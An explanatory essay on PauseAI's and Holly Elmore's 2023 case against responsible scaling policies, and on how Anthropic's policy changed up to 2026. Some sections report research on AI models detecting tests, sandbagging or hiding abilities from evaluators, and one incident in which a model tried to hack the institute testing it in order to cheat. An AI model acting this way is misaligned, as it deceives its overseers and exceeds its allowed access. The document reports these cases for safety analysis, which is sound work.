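# Holly Elmore and PauseAI's critique of responsible scaling policies in 2023

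## Responsible scaling policies and the pause protests of autumn 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI developer's statement of which capabilities it can handle safely and when it would stop building or releasing stronger models until its protections improve. Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and over the following weeks several well-known people in AI safety urged other developers and governments to take up the idea. Meanwhile, a small protest movement was calling for a global halt to work on frontier models, the general systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Holly Elmore organised the movement's protests in San Francisco, and PauseAI, a group that started in the Netherlands, organised most of the others.

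Both camps accepted that AI companies might have to stop, but they disagreed about what should trigger the stop. An RSP is a conditional pause: it lets a company go on training larger models until a test gives it a reason to halt. Elmore and PauseAI wanted development to halt at once and restart only when it was safe. Their position implies that RSPs put the burden of proof on the wrong side, rely on companies to restrain themselves, and make continued scaling look legitimate while a real pause drops off the agenda. Elmore and PauseAI seldom put it that way, and other critics made similar points in the same weeks.

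### How a responsible scaling policy works

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed much of the design of RSPs with ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and has since renamed itself METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023, defines an RSP as a policy that states what level of AI capability a developer is "prepared to handle safely" with its current protections, and when further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous.

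One of ARC Evals' examples of how a responsible scaling policy would work concerns a future language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer has committed in advance to run a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model is capable of something dangerous. If the test finds this ability, the developer needs two protections. It must prevent users from getting the help, either because the model refuses or because monitoring stops them, and it must prevent thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone who has them can run and alter. Without the first protection, the developer must keep the model out of use, even inside the company. Without the second, it must secure the weights as well as it can and train no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. With both in place, it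 may continue. ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to check compliance, and it wanted no rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

ARC Evals thought that if a model had the potential to cause human extinction, adequate protections might depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict, and an RSP might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. An RSP of this design also lets a developer keep scaling instead of pausing in some scenarios, if the developer thinks its rivals' scaling is unacceptably dangerous and has exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must then tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe.

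ARC Evals toned down its claims within about a month. In the original wording, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, adopting an RSP should signal that a developer "will in fact" recognise when scaling has become too dangerous. In the current text, it should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so. On 26 October 2023 the group also rewrote a paragraph near the top, because some readers worried that it would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause. In the revised paragraph, ARC Evals expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and describes RSPs as a first step.

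### Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect a week before ARC Evals published its definition. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company loosely modeled the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that govern American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) ties a capability level to required protections.

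| Level | What the model can do | Needed to store the weights | Needed to use or release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly poses no risk of catastrophe, like a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Current good practice, such as usage rules and training to refuse harmful requests |
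| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and that states can beat only at significant expense | Experts must try to extract dangerous help and fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | No definition in 2023 | No definition in 2023 | No definition in 2023 |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought there was a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3. A model reaches ASL-3 if, after extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost, it could either substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or achieve a 50% success rate on a set of tasks designed to detect early signs of self-replication. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests does not lower its level,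 since someone who stole the model could cheaply remove that training.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that the same result would have taken without better training techniques), and also every three months, to catch improvements made after training. Because a model grows between tests, the company aimed for the tests to trigger while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the level that worried it. A model that only just avoids triggering one test can have grown at most fourfold by the next, so the tests should catch it with some room to spare. This depends on the tests finding what the model can do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put an upper bound on the capabilities of a generative model.

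If Anthropic already has the storage protections for the next level when an alarm occurs, it switches them on and continues training. If it doesn't, it pauses and investigates. If the investigation shows that the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes new tests, amends the policy and resumes. If it shows that the model is close to the next level, training stays stopped until Anthropic has defined the level after that and put the required protections in place. If the model has already reached the next level, the company locks down the weights immediately, and a group including the chief executive considers whether to delete them. Anthropic therefore judges both whether the alarm was false and whether the required protections are in place.

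Anthropic also controls the policy's text. Its board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that can choose some of the directors. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless scaling making global catastrophe imminent, the company could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. It also made some commitments that would make a halt easier to carry out. A Responsible Scaling Officer reports to the board and the trust every quarter, and Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training.

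Anthropic said its policy was meant to enable the safe use of more powerful models, not to prohibit them. It acknowledged that it had yet to write the higher safety levels, comparing the process to "building the airplane while flying it", and promised only that it would define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It also said that the higher levels might require affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which was "generally not possible today". A supporter of the policy can read that as a reason why scaling will eventually have to stop, while Elmore would see it as a reason to stop now.

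GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic moved to the third version of its policy in 2026.

### Elmore, PauseAI and the pause they wanted

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work at a think tank. She had heard arguments about AI risk during about ten years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but had never worked on the subject. That changed in April 2023, according to her account in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview with The Inside View from early 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had just published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and polls showed wide public support for the idea. People in AI safety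 had always told her that campaigning was pointless because the public would not understand, and she thought the polls removed that excuse. When others were less keen than she expected, she started campaigning herself.

In September 2023 Elmore published a long essay defending public campaigning. She distinguished the inside game, seeking change from within institutions, from the outside game, putting public pressure on them. She argued that AI safety had relied almost entirely on the inside game, and that people who worked for AI companies or depended on their goodwill risked capture by the industry. Her outside-game demand was a pause, which she defines in the interview as an "indefinite global pause on the development of more advanced AI", ideally under a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. She also says there that she would give up the campaign once somebody had solved safety.

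The demand rested on Elmore's view that developers should have to prove it was safe for them to proceed. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, an October 2023 conversation with Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety, she said she wanted to get out of "this bizarre situation where we have to prove that AI is dangerous". She added that she was not sure there was a safe way to find out. Miles came to think that pausing was better than not pausing, but he doubted that campaigning for a pause would make the world better, because he thought political action so often has the opposite of its intended effect.

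Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, the group first aimed to persuade one government to host an international summit, reasoning that countries are in a race just as companies are and that only a treaty can stop them all together. The British government announced such a summit five weeks after PauseAI's first protest, though the timing alone does not show that the protest influenced the decision. That autumn PauseAI demanded an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development, which was close in substance to Elmore's demand. Elmore was then an independent organiser who worked with the group. She later set up PauseAI US, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) identifies her as its founder.

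### The protests

On 19 September, the day Anthropic's policy took effect, Elmore (2023) used *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* to call people to Meta's office in the city. She objected to Meta publishing its models' weights, because anyone could then remove the safety measures and nobody could take the models back. The protest called for "responsible release", and by her count 25 people came. The announcement, carried in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), quotes Elmore contrasting Meta with the other top AI labs, which had no such plans to keep releasing their weights. That contrast places Anthropic among the companies doing better on this one point.

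The protests of 21 October came closer to the subject of RSPs. PauseAI and its collaborators announced them for seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. Elmore promoted them in a post titled *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, which suggests how small the movement was. One participant in San Francisco estimated that 30 to 40 people attended there, and that he already knew about 80% of them from the local rationalist, effective altruist and AI alignment circles. He guessed that two or three thousand passers-by had noticed the protest, and saw no sign yet of an independent movement. Answering a question under the announcement, Elmore explained that the protests were aimed at the governments attending the British summit, and that the organisers were pressing for limits on computing power as the most immediate way to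 address the creation of frontier models.

PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the day the summit opened there. Its demand to policymakers repeated the October wording: "Regulations and hardware restrictions should apply before training has started". It argued that the spread of a capability is very hard to control once the capability exists. PauseAI (2023) asked companies only to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. The group expected little from the hosts. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had called a pause premature and did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting.

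Neither the October demands nor the Bletchley ones mention RSPs or Anthropic, but they conflict with Anthropic's policy on one point. That policy also requires certain protections before the company trains an ASL-3 model, but the company learns that it is approaching ASL-3 by testing a model during training. Under PauseAI's rule, a government would decide before the training run began. The British government was leaning towards the companies' approach. Anthropic welcomed the government's advocacy of a Responsible Capability Scaling protocol in a safety statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and presented its own RSP as an example.

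### The written exchange, and what the campaigners said about RSPs

Supporters of RSPs defended them in writing while the protests went on. On 14 October Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, told pause campaigners in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) that anyone with a condition in mind for ending a pause should campaign to have it written into RSPs. Later that month, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano backed RSPs but said voluntary ones could not replace regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted and whose wife is Anthropic's president, published *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) on 27 October. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, and defended RSPs as a compromise with people who disagreed. The summit began five days later. About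 a hundred people were invited, and all 28 countries present signed a declaration that acknowledged the risks of AI but did not bind anyone to act on them.

Statements from those months in which Elmore or PauseAI discuss RSPs by name are hard to find, so their critique has to be pieced together from their broader statements about proof, industry and public pressure, and from some later remarks. The bluntest reply to Hubinger came from another campaigner, Greg Colbourn, whose British petition for a worldwide moratorium had 48 signatures, according to a newsletter from the Campaign for AI Safety (2023). On 15 October Colbourn wrote that the request was simply to stop building bigger AIs, and that the companies' complicated frameworks did everything possible to let them "continue business as usual". He was willing to work through RSPs if the idea stuck, but only with thresholds that current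 models had already passed. He was speaking for himself, so his words are not evidence of what Elmore or PauseAI thought.

PauseAI did mention RSPs in 2024, after sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May to publish them. It remarked that companies had ignored their earlier voluntary commitments. Elmore has since criticized voluntary safety commitments in a forum comment comparing the AI safety movement with the campaign against slavery, writing that neither cause should be left to "the whims of the guilty parties".

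Elmore criticized the method itself most directly in the interview of early 2024. She found it "very convenient" that people had come to believe that the way to do AI safety was to develop a model and then evaluate it. She allowed that one might hope to catch a problem before it became too dangerous if the steps were small enough, but objected that this still meant "building stuff that you don't know is safe first".

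## Whether developers may build first and test afterwards

Elmore's objection to RSPs starts with the question of who has to prove what. She never set it out as a formal argument, but her essay of September 2023, her dialogue with Miles that October and her interview of early 2024 supply most of the parts:

1. A developer should have to show that a more advanced model is safe before building it. Nobody else should have to show that it is dangerous.
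2. An RSP lets the developer carry on until a test finds a danger.
3. Testing a model means building it first, at a time when nobody knows whether it is safe.
4. So an RSP lets developers build things that they have not shown to be safe.

Elmore stated the first premise most often. In the essay she said her broad goal was to shift the burden of proof onto the companies, and complained that by default they could proceed until somebody proved their product too dangerous. The third premise comes from her complaint to Michaël Trazzi of The Inside View that what now counted as cutting-edge safety work was "just a form of development". The second is an inference from these remarks, which were about the industry as a whole.

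Anthropic could dispute this criticism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This commitment places a duty on the developer before training. But it covers only models capable of catastrophic harm, and someone must first determine which models those are. Until then, development continues by default. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in an interview that Adam Scholl quoted in a comment under Hubinger's post, saying that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

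Others rejected the first premise outright. Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that since societies do not pause most new technologies, anyone who wants a moratorium on AI must show that its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks. Elmore thought this reasoning relied too heavily on the word "technology". She told Trazzi that people put AI in a category they believe always turns out fine, when they should ask what mechanised intelligence in particular would do.

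Miles defended the usual approach for most AI. Companies release a product, people find its faults and complain, governments step in, and the companies fix it. He said that requiring every company to prove in advance that its system had no problems would delay solutions to many other problems. Elmore asked what would happen if a powerful AI's early mistakes were too big to correct. Miles agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was different, because it might pursue what it wanted instead of what people wanted. Their exchange suggests that the burden of proof should depend on how bad the first failure could be. Belrose's default suits products whose failures people can survive and learn from, but Elmore's is more suitable if people might not survive the first failure.

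No developer can prove that a model carries zero risk. Elmore thought campaigning could avoid the question of how much risk to accept for how much benefit, because most people are risk-averse about something this large. That may be true of the public, but a regulator would still need a standard for how much risk to allow.

### When to stop

Some people who liked the idea of a pause wanted it to begin just short of the dangerous point, so that researchers could first learn from the most advanced models that were still safe. RSPs rest on a similar hope and use tests to find the stopping point. Elmore objected in her essay that nobody knows where the dangerous point is. She also argued that a pause that begins right next to it is fragile, since anyone who breaks the pause needs only one more step to reach danger. Finally, she argued that a campaign cannot aim for an exact date, because winning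 support for a pause and putting it into effect will take an unknown length of time.

Elmore was blunter in the interview, calling the idea that developers would know where the cliff was "just so ridiculous", because anyone who knew that would already have solved much of the safety problem. She wasn't counting on a smaller disaster to warn everyone in time, and she expected public support to weaken as people came to rely on AI at work or for company. Anthropic partly conceded the point about the cliff in 2023. It modelled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels, the highest of which cover pathogens that already exist. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* acknowledges that the AI levels above the company's capabilities at the time describe systems nobody has ever built.

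Elmore herself raised a danger of stopping early. If a pause limits computing power while training methods keep improving, the first big training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in ability, perhaps past the dangerous point. She allowed that this could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She suggested letting the permitted amount of computing power rise on a fixed schedule, or controlling chip production more tightly. On balance, she still expected a pause to give safety research more time, while Belrose expected it to make that research worse by confining researchers to models like GPT-4.

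Karnofsky has since agreed with Belrose on that question, at least for 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the third version of its policy, which he explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026. In the discussion that followed, he argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse on the merits than one at about the point where the original RSP implied a halt. He wrote that the world would have lost a lot of useful alignment research and other learning, with almost no reduction in catastrophic risk. In October 2023, by contrast, he had wanted the world to pause at once.

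Karnofsky has a good case about what happened, since the models that followed GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe and researchers learned from them. But nobody could be sure of that in 2023, and Elmore's argument was about what to do under that uncertainty. The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to win a pause. In the same discussion, a critic of RSPs replied that a short pause would have been of little use on its own, and that the main reason to support one was that it would have made later pauses much more likely. Anthropic was also no longer offering the later halt that Karnofsky preferred, because its new policy had just dropped the implied promise to stop even if other developers did not.

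### Hubinger's resumption condition

Hubinger thought that pause campaigners and supporters of RSPs should want the same thing. Anyone who calls for a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it, and an RSP can set out that resumption condition. The developer stops when a model reaches a certain capability and resumes when it meets a certain safety target. A call to "pause", by contrast, did not specify a policy. Hubinger wrote that companies and governments did not know how to respond to it, and that nobody was really campaigning for the six-month pause in the open letter.

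He sympathised with people who wanted a full stop but thought it was unrealistic for the time being, because companies and governments would have to give up something valuable now, and they are much more willing to give up something they might have later. Even if a stop was the aim, he thought the best way to get it was through RSPs with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

This works only if someone can tell when a model has reached a threshold and when it is safe to continue. Hubinger relied on two kinds of test for this. A capability evaluation finds out whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers, and a safety evaluation finds out whether it would try. Capability evaluations are enough while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Once a model might be able to take control from people, only a safety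 evaluation can justify continuing.

Hubinger had already explained how far he trusted each kind of test in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, also from 2023. The simplest method is to give the model a task and watch what it does. He thought this would fail with advanced models, because a model that can detect a test can give whatever answer serves its goals. It can even behave well until it sees evidence that no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for the testers to factor.

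A stronger method is to train the model on the task first. If the training rewards success, a model could still hide an ability by never succeeding, which leaves nothing to reward. If the training uses worked examples of the same kind as the test questions, the model would have to interfere with its own training to hide the ability. Hubinger thought this so difficult that such tests would be reliable until models were well beyond human ability. But these tests show only what a model can do after being trained on the task, not what it would choose to do.

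That left safety evaluations without a method. Hubinger hoped that researchers would eventually understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden aims, and he wanted RSPs to contain an "explicitly empty hole" until they could. If developers reached the dangerous level before then, they would have to stop scaling and work on developing the missing method.

Greg Colbourn, who just wanted companies to stop building bigger AIs, found the complaint about vagueness enraging. He wrote that people could work out later whether, when and how to restart. He said AI companies that didn't know how to respond were like fossil fuel companies that couldn't think what to do about climate change.

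Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, would have let development resume only after an affirmative demonstration that the risk was gone. He objected to presuming that a pause would be temporary and end "once" the right protections were ready, because there might be no way to make the next generation of models safe. He wanted developers to satisfy outside bodies, partly because a company that judges for itself is under competitive pressure to resume.

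Elmore had addressed the complaint in her essay some weeks before Hubinger made it. She argued that campaigners supply the spirit of the law and legislators write the letter of it, so a detailed proposal would not survive the legislature anyway. She told Miles that a broad message is less specific but no less correct, since a campaigner can push in a direction without specifying exactly where to end up.

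This is a fair account of what protests can do, but Elmore's wording shows why Hubinger wanted more. She described the pause in three ways that would each be a different law. In the essay, she asked for a moratorium on developing frontier models. When Miles worried that "Pause AI" might delay useful, narrow systems, she said she did mean a pause on development and deployment, but added "I think". To Trazzi, she described a halt to training that takes significantly more resources than current models need. PauseAI was more definite. It asked for regulation and hardware restrictions that would apply before training began, so it was unfair to say the campaign asked for no particular policy.

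Elmore was also unsure what should end the pause. When a listener to the interview asked whether enough investment in safety would make a pause unnecessary, she said no number of researchers or amount of money could settle the question. She could imagine a breakthrough that let researchers predict what a model would do from its weights, without running it. But she thought the problem might have no solution, and that if fifty years of pausing brought no progress, the case for stopping permanently would be clearer.

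The breakthrough she imagined is very close to what Hubinger wanted to fill the gap with. They nearly agree on what should end a halt, and disagree mainly about when it should begin. If Elmore took his advice and had her condition written into an RSP, developers could keep building larger models until a capability evaluation triggered a halt. She told Trazzi that she would accept something like this as a second best. A set of demanding tasks would define the ceiling, so a model that could run a town by itself, for example, would count as unsafe.

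### One training run under two rules

Suppose a developer has a model that showed no warning signs in its last tests, and wants to train a successor with sixteen times the effective compute. The table compares what would happen under Anthropic's 2023 policy and under Elmore's pause.

| | Anthropic's 2023 policy | Elmore's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer may start, because its last tests raised no alarm | The developer may not start until it has shown that going ahead is safe |
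| During training | The developer tests for dangerous abilities at four times and sixteen times the compute, and every three months | There is no training |
| If a test finds danger | The developer stops until it has the required protections | The question does not arise for a model that nobody has built |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The developer investigates and decides whether the alarm was false | The run does not start |
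| Who decides when to go on | The developer | Governments, ideally under a treaty |

The two rules differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it soon was for Anthropic. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it no longer had a convincing argument that the risk of its models helping novices make chemical or biological weapons was small. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects AI companies to be in it for a long time.

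The episode counts partly against Elmore's second premise. Anthropic added protections when it could no longer show that its model was safe enough without them, rather than waiting for proof of danger. This is the burden of proof Elmore wanted, but Anthropic applied it to safeguards and not to building the model, which already existed by then. The safeguards were also feasible, whereas at the next level the policy would have required a long halt. Karnofsky writes that at that level he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

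Elmore's rule avoids that pressure by making doubt a reason to wait. But if the evidence stays inconclusive for years, the whole industry has to wait that long. It is also hard to see what a developer could show about a model that has not been built. Elmore suggested to Trazzi that theoretical work and safer designs might still produce results if they got the money and attention of a Manhattan Project.

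### How far the tests can be trusted

The case for building first depends on the tests catching a danger in time. Hubinger had written that careful developers could make capability evaluations reliable and robust. On 22 November 2023 David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. He wrote that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and that a model connected to tools and other software can do much more than the model alone. A developer that tests its own model has privileged access, but it is competing with the ingenuity of the entire world. Krueger thought it would take at least years of research to find out whether Hubinger was right.

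Hubinger replied within hours that this was a very good point and that his statement had probably been too strong. He still thought the problem manageable. He wrote that step-by-step reasoning did not help much on most tasks, and that the gains from such techniques were small next to those from scaling. He added that developers could test directly for the skills that make tools more useful, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors. If a model passed a set threshold on those tests, an RSP could restrict it to settings where the developer had already tested the surrounding software.

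Krueger's argument about reasoning has held up better. The leading developers now train their models to reason at length because it improves the results so much. Hubinger's remedy is still sound for a model that stays with its developer, but it doesn't help once the weights have been published or stolen.

Later work on capability evaluations mostly supports Krueger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it extremely likely that the tests of the time would miss important threats or fail to bring out all of a model's abilities. Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by working on versions without safety training, or by training a model specifically for dangerous tasks, but they lose that advantage if the weights leak. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) questioned the method Hubinger trusted most,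 training on worked examples. A model might do a task best with an inhuman strategy, and teaching it to imitate people would then hide its real ability. It might also need more examples than the testers have.

Deliberate concealment had not been found outside experiments by the end of 2025. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, says that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously.

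Safety evaluations have a more serious problem, which Hubinger raised in 2023. Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

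These scores measure what models can notice when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes separate evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. When researchers suppressed this awareness in a model, covert harmful behaviour became more common, and when they added awareness it became rarer. A safety evaluation can therefore make a model look better behaved than it will be in use.

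Testing can itself be risky, which bears on Elmore's doubt that there is a safe way to find out. AISI describes a hacking test that it had mistakenly made impossible to solve honestly. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's testing systems. It did no damage and no information leaked, but a more capable model might have got further.

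The plan Hubinger sketched in 2023 relied on researchers learning to understand very powerful models before developers built them, rather than on observing the models' behaviour to establish that they were safe. In February 2026, Karnofsky still saw a real chance that this understanding would remain deeply limited and that people would have to make an educated guess about the risk. Under Hubinger's plan, a developer in that position would have to stop training larger models.

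## Whether a company can be trusted to stop itself

Even perfect tests would not ensure that a company stops when it gets a bad result. Under an RSP, the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, decides what the results mean and can amend the policy. If it stops, it loses revenue and its place among its rivals, and it loses the most when they are close behind. Critics of RSPs conclude that a company in this position will usually find a reason to continue.

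In 2023, Aguirre asked for outside bodies to decide when a halt could end. He argued that a paused company's competitors keep advancing, so the longer the halt lasts, the more the company gains by declaring the problem solved. The argument also weakens Amodei's assurance, in an interview with Logan Bartlett that autumn, that the policy slows Anthropic only where absolutely necessary, because Anthropic decides what is necessary.

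Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

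### Elmore's account of capture

Elmore's explanation focuses more on the people at AI companies than on the companies' rules. In her 2023 essay and her interview with Trazzi, she said the companies hired the people most worried about AI, who then grew quiet and came to treat building and testing models as safety work. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If she is right, a large safety team does not make a company more likely to stop, because the people who might have demanded a halt from outside are helping with the next model.

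Karnofsky's career fits this account uncomfortably well. In 2023 he wanted an immediate worldwide pause and helped develop the idea of RSPs. He has since joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its RSP that removed the promise to halt. In February 2026 he wrote that binding commitments had proved harder to get right than he had expected. His history cannot show whether he changed his mind because of capture or because he learned from two years of experience, but he gives detailed reasons that a reader can check.

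The prediction that safety-minded employees go quiet has held up less well. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Others have left and spoken out. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, addressed more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Some of this is compatible with Elmore's account, since the signatories could keep building models while they waited for the government, and Coxon spoke after leaving.

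The usual reply to Elmore is that safety staff change what a company builds. Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. He writes that researchers prioritized a system of filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons largely because the RSP created pressure to do so. Getting it to work required many teams that had other priorities, and the written policy gave the responsible officer grounds to insist. Karnofsky doubts that the company would have reached the same level of protection without something much like an RSP, though he is unsure the result was worth the effort. This is good evidence that insiders can make a model safer to release, but Elmore's complaint was that they do not stop the company from building the next one.

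### Outside checks

Christiano, who defended RSPs, wanted independent parties to check whether a developer was keeping to its policy. He still thought a weak policy was better than none, partly because a published commitment gives outsiders something specific to criticise and press the company to improve.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In April 2026, an amendment gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by November, evaluators from METR and two other organisations were working inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. But the company can still refuse outside testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, drawing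 on the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

None of these outsiders can order a halt. Under the rules that took effect in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

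### How the promise changed

Anthropic loosened parts of its policy several times before it gave up its promise to pause. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six. It also dropped the requirement that tests trigger while a model was still a sixfold distance from danger, because nobody could yet predict that distance with confidence. It downgraded the threshold for self-replication as well, so that a model reaching it would require further testing and faster preparation, but no longer automatically require stronger protections.

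In the same month, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

Anthropic made two further changes as it approached the ASL-3 level. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it switched on its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against its own sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some were good. Rushed tests are worse tests, and few employees would be able to steal a model. It also tightened some rules, adding a threshold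 for models that speed up AI research and requiring an affirmative case that a model was still far from the dangerous thresholds. Still, even if a company can explain each amendment, together they can take it a long way from its original promise.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. The table compares it with the version before.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
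|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable | To keep at least the existing ASL-3 protections, and to publish regular risk reports and safety goals |
| If stronger protections are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No general duty to pause; delay in two situations |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, while pressing the government to act | Stronger protections are recommendations for the whole industry |

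Anthropic had concluded that the total risk from all developers is what matters. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore says it will advocate its recommendations for the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

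Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

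Under these conditions, Anthropic must wait when it is so far ahead that waiting would do it little harm, or when all its rivals are already careful. It has no duty to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worried Aguirre and one the company considers likely enough to plan for. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

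Later versions have not restored the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. Every company is already free to decide whether to pause, and the old wording was meant to limit that freedom.

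### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky defended the change in a post, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI confirms that the policy had an escape clause, which became broader over time. The first version allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, the company could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

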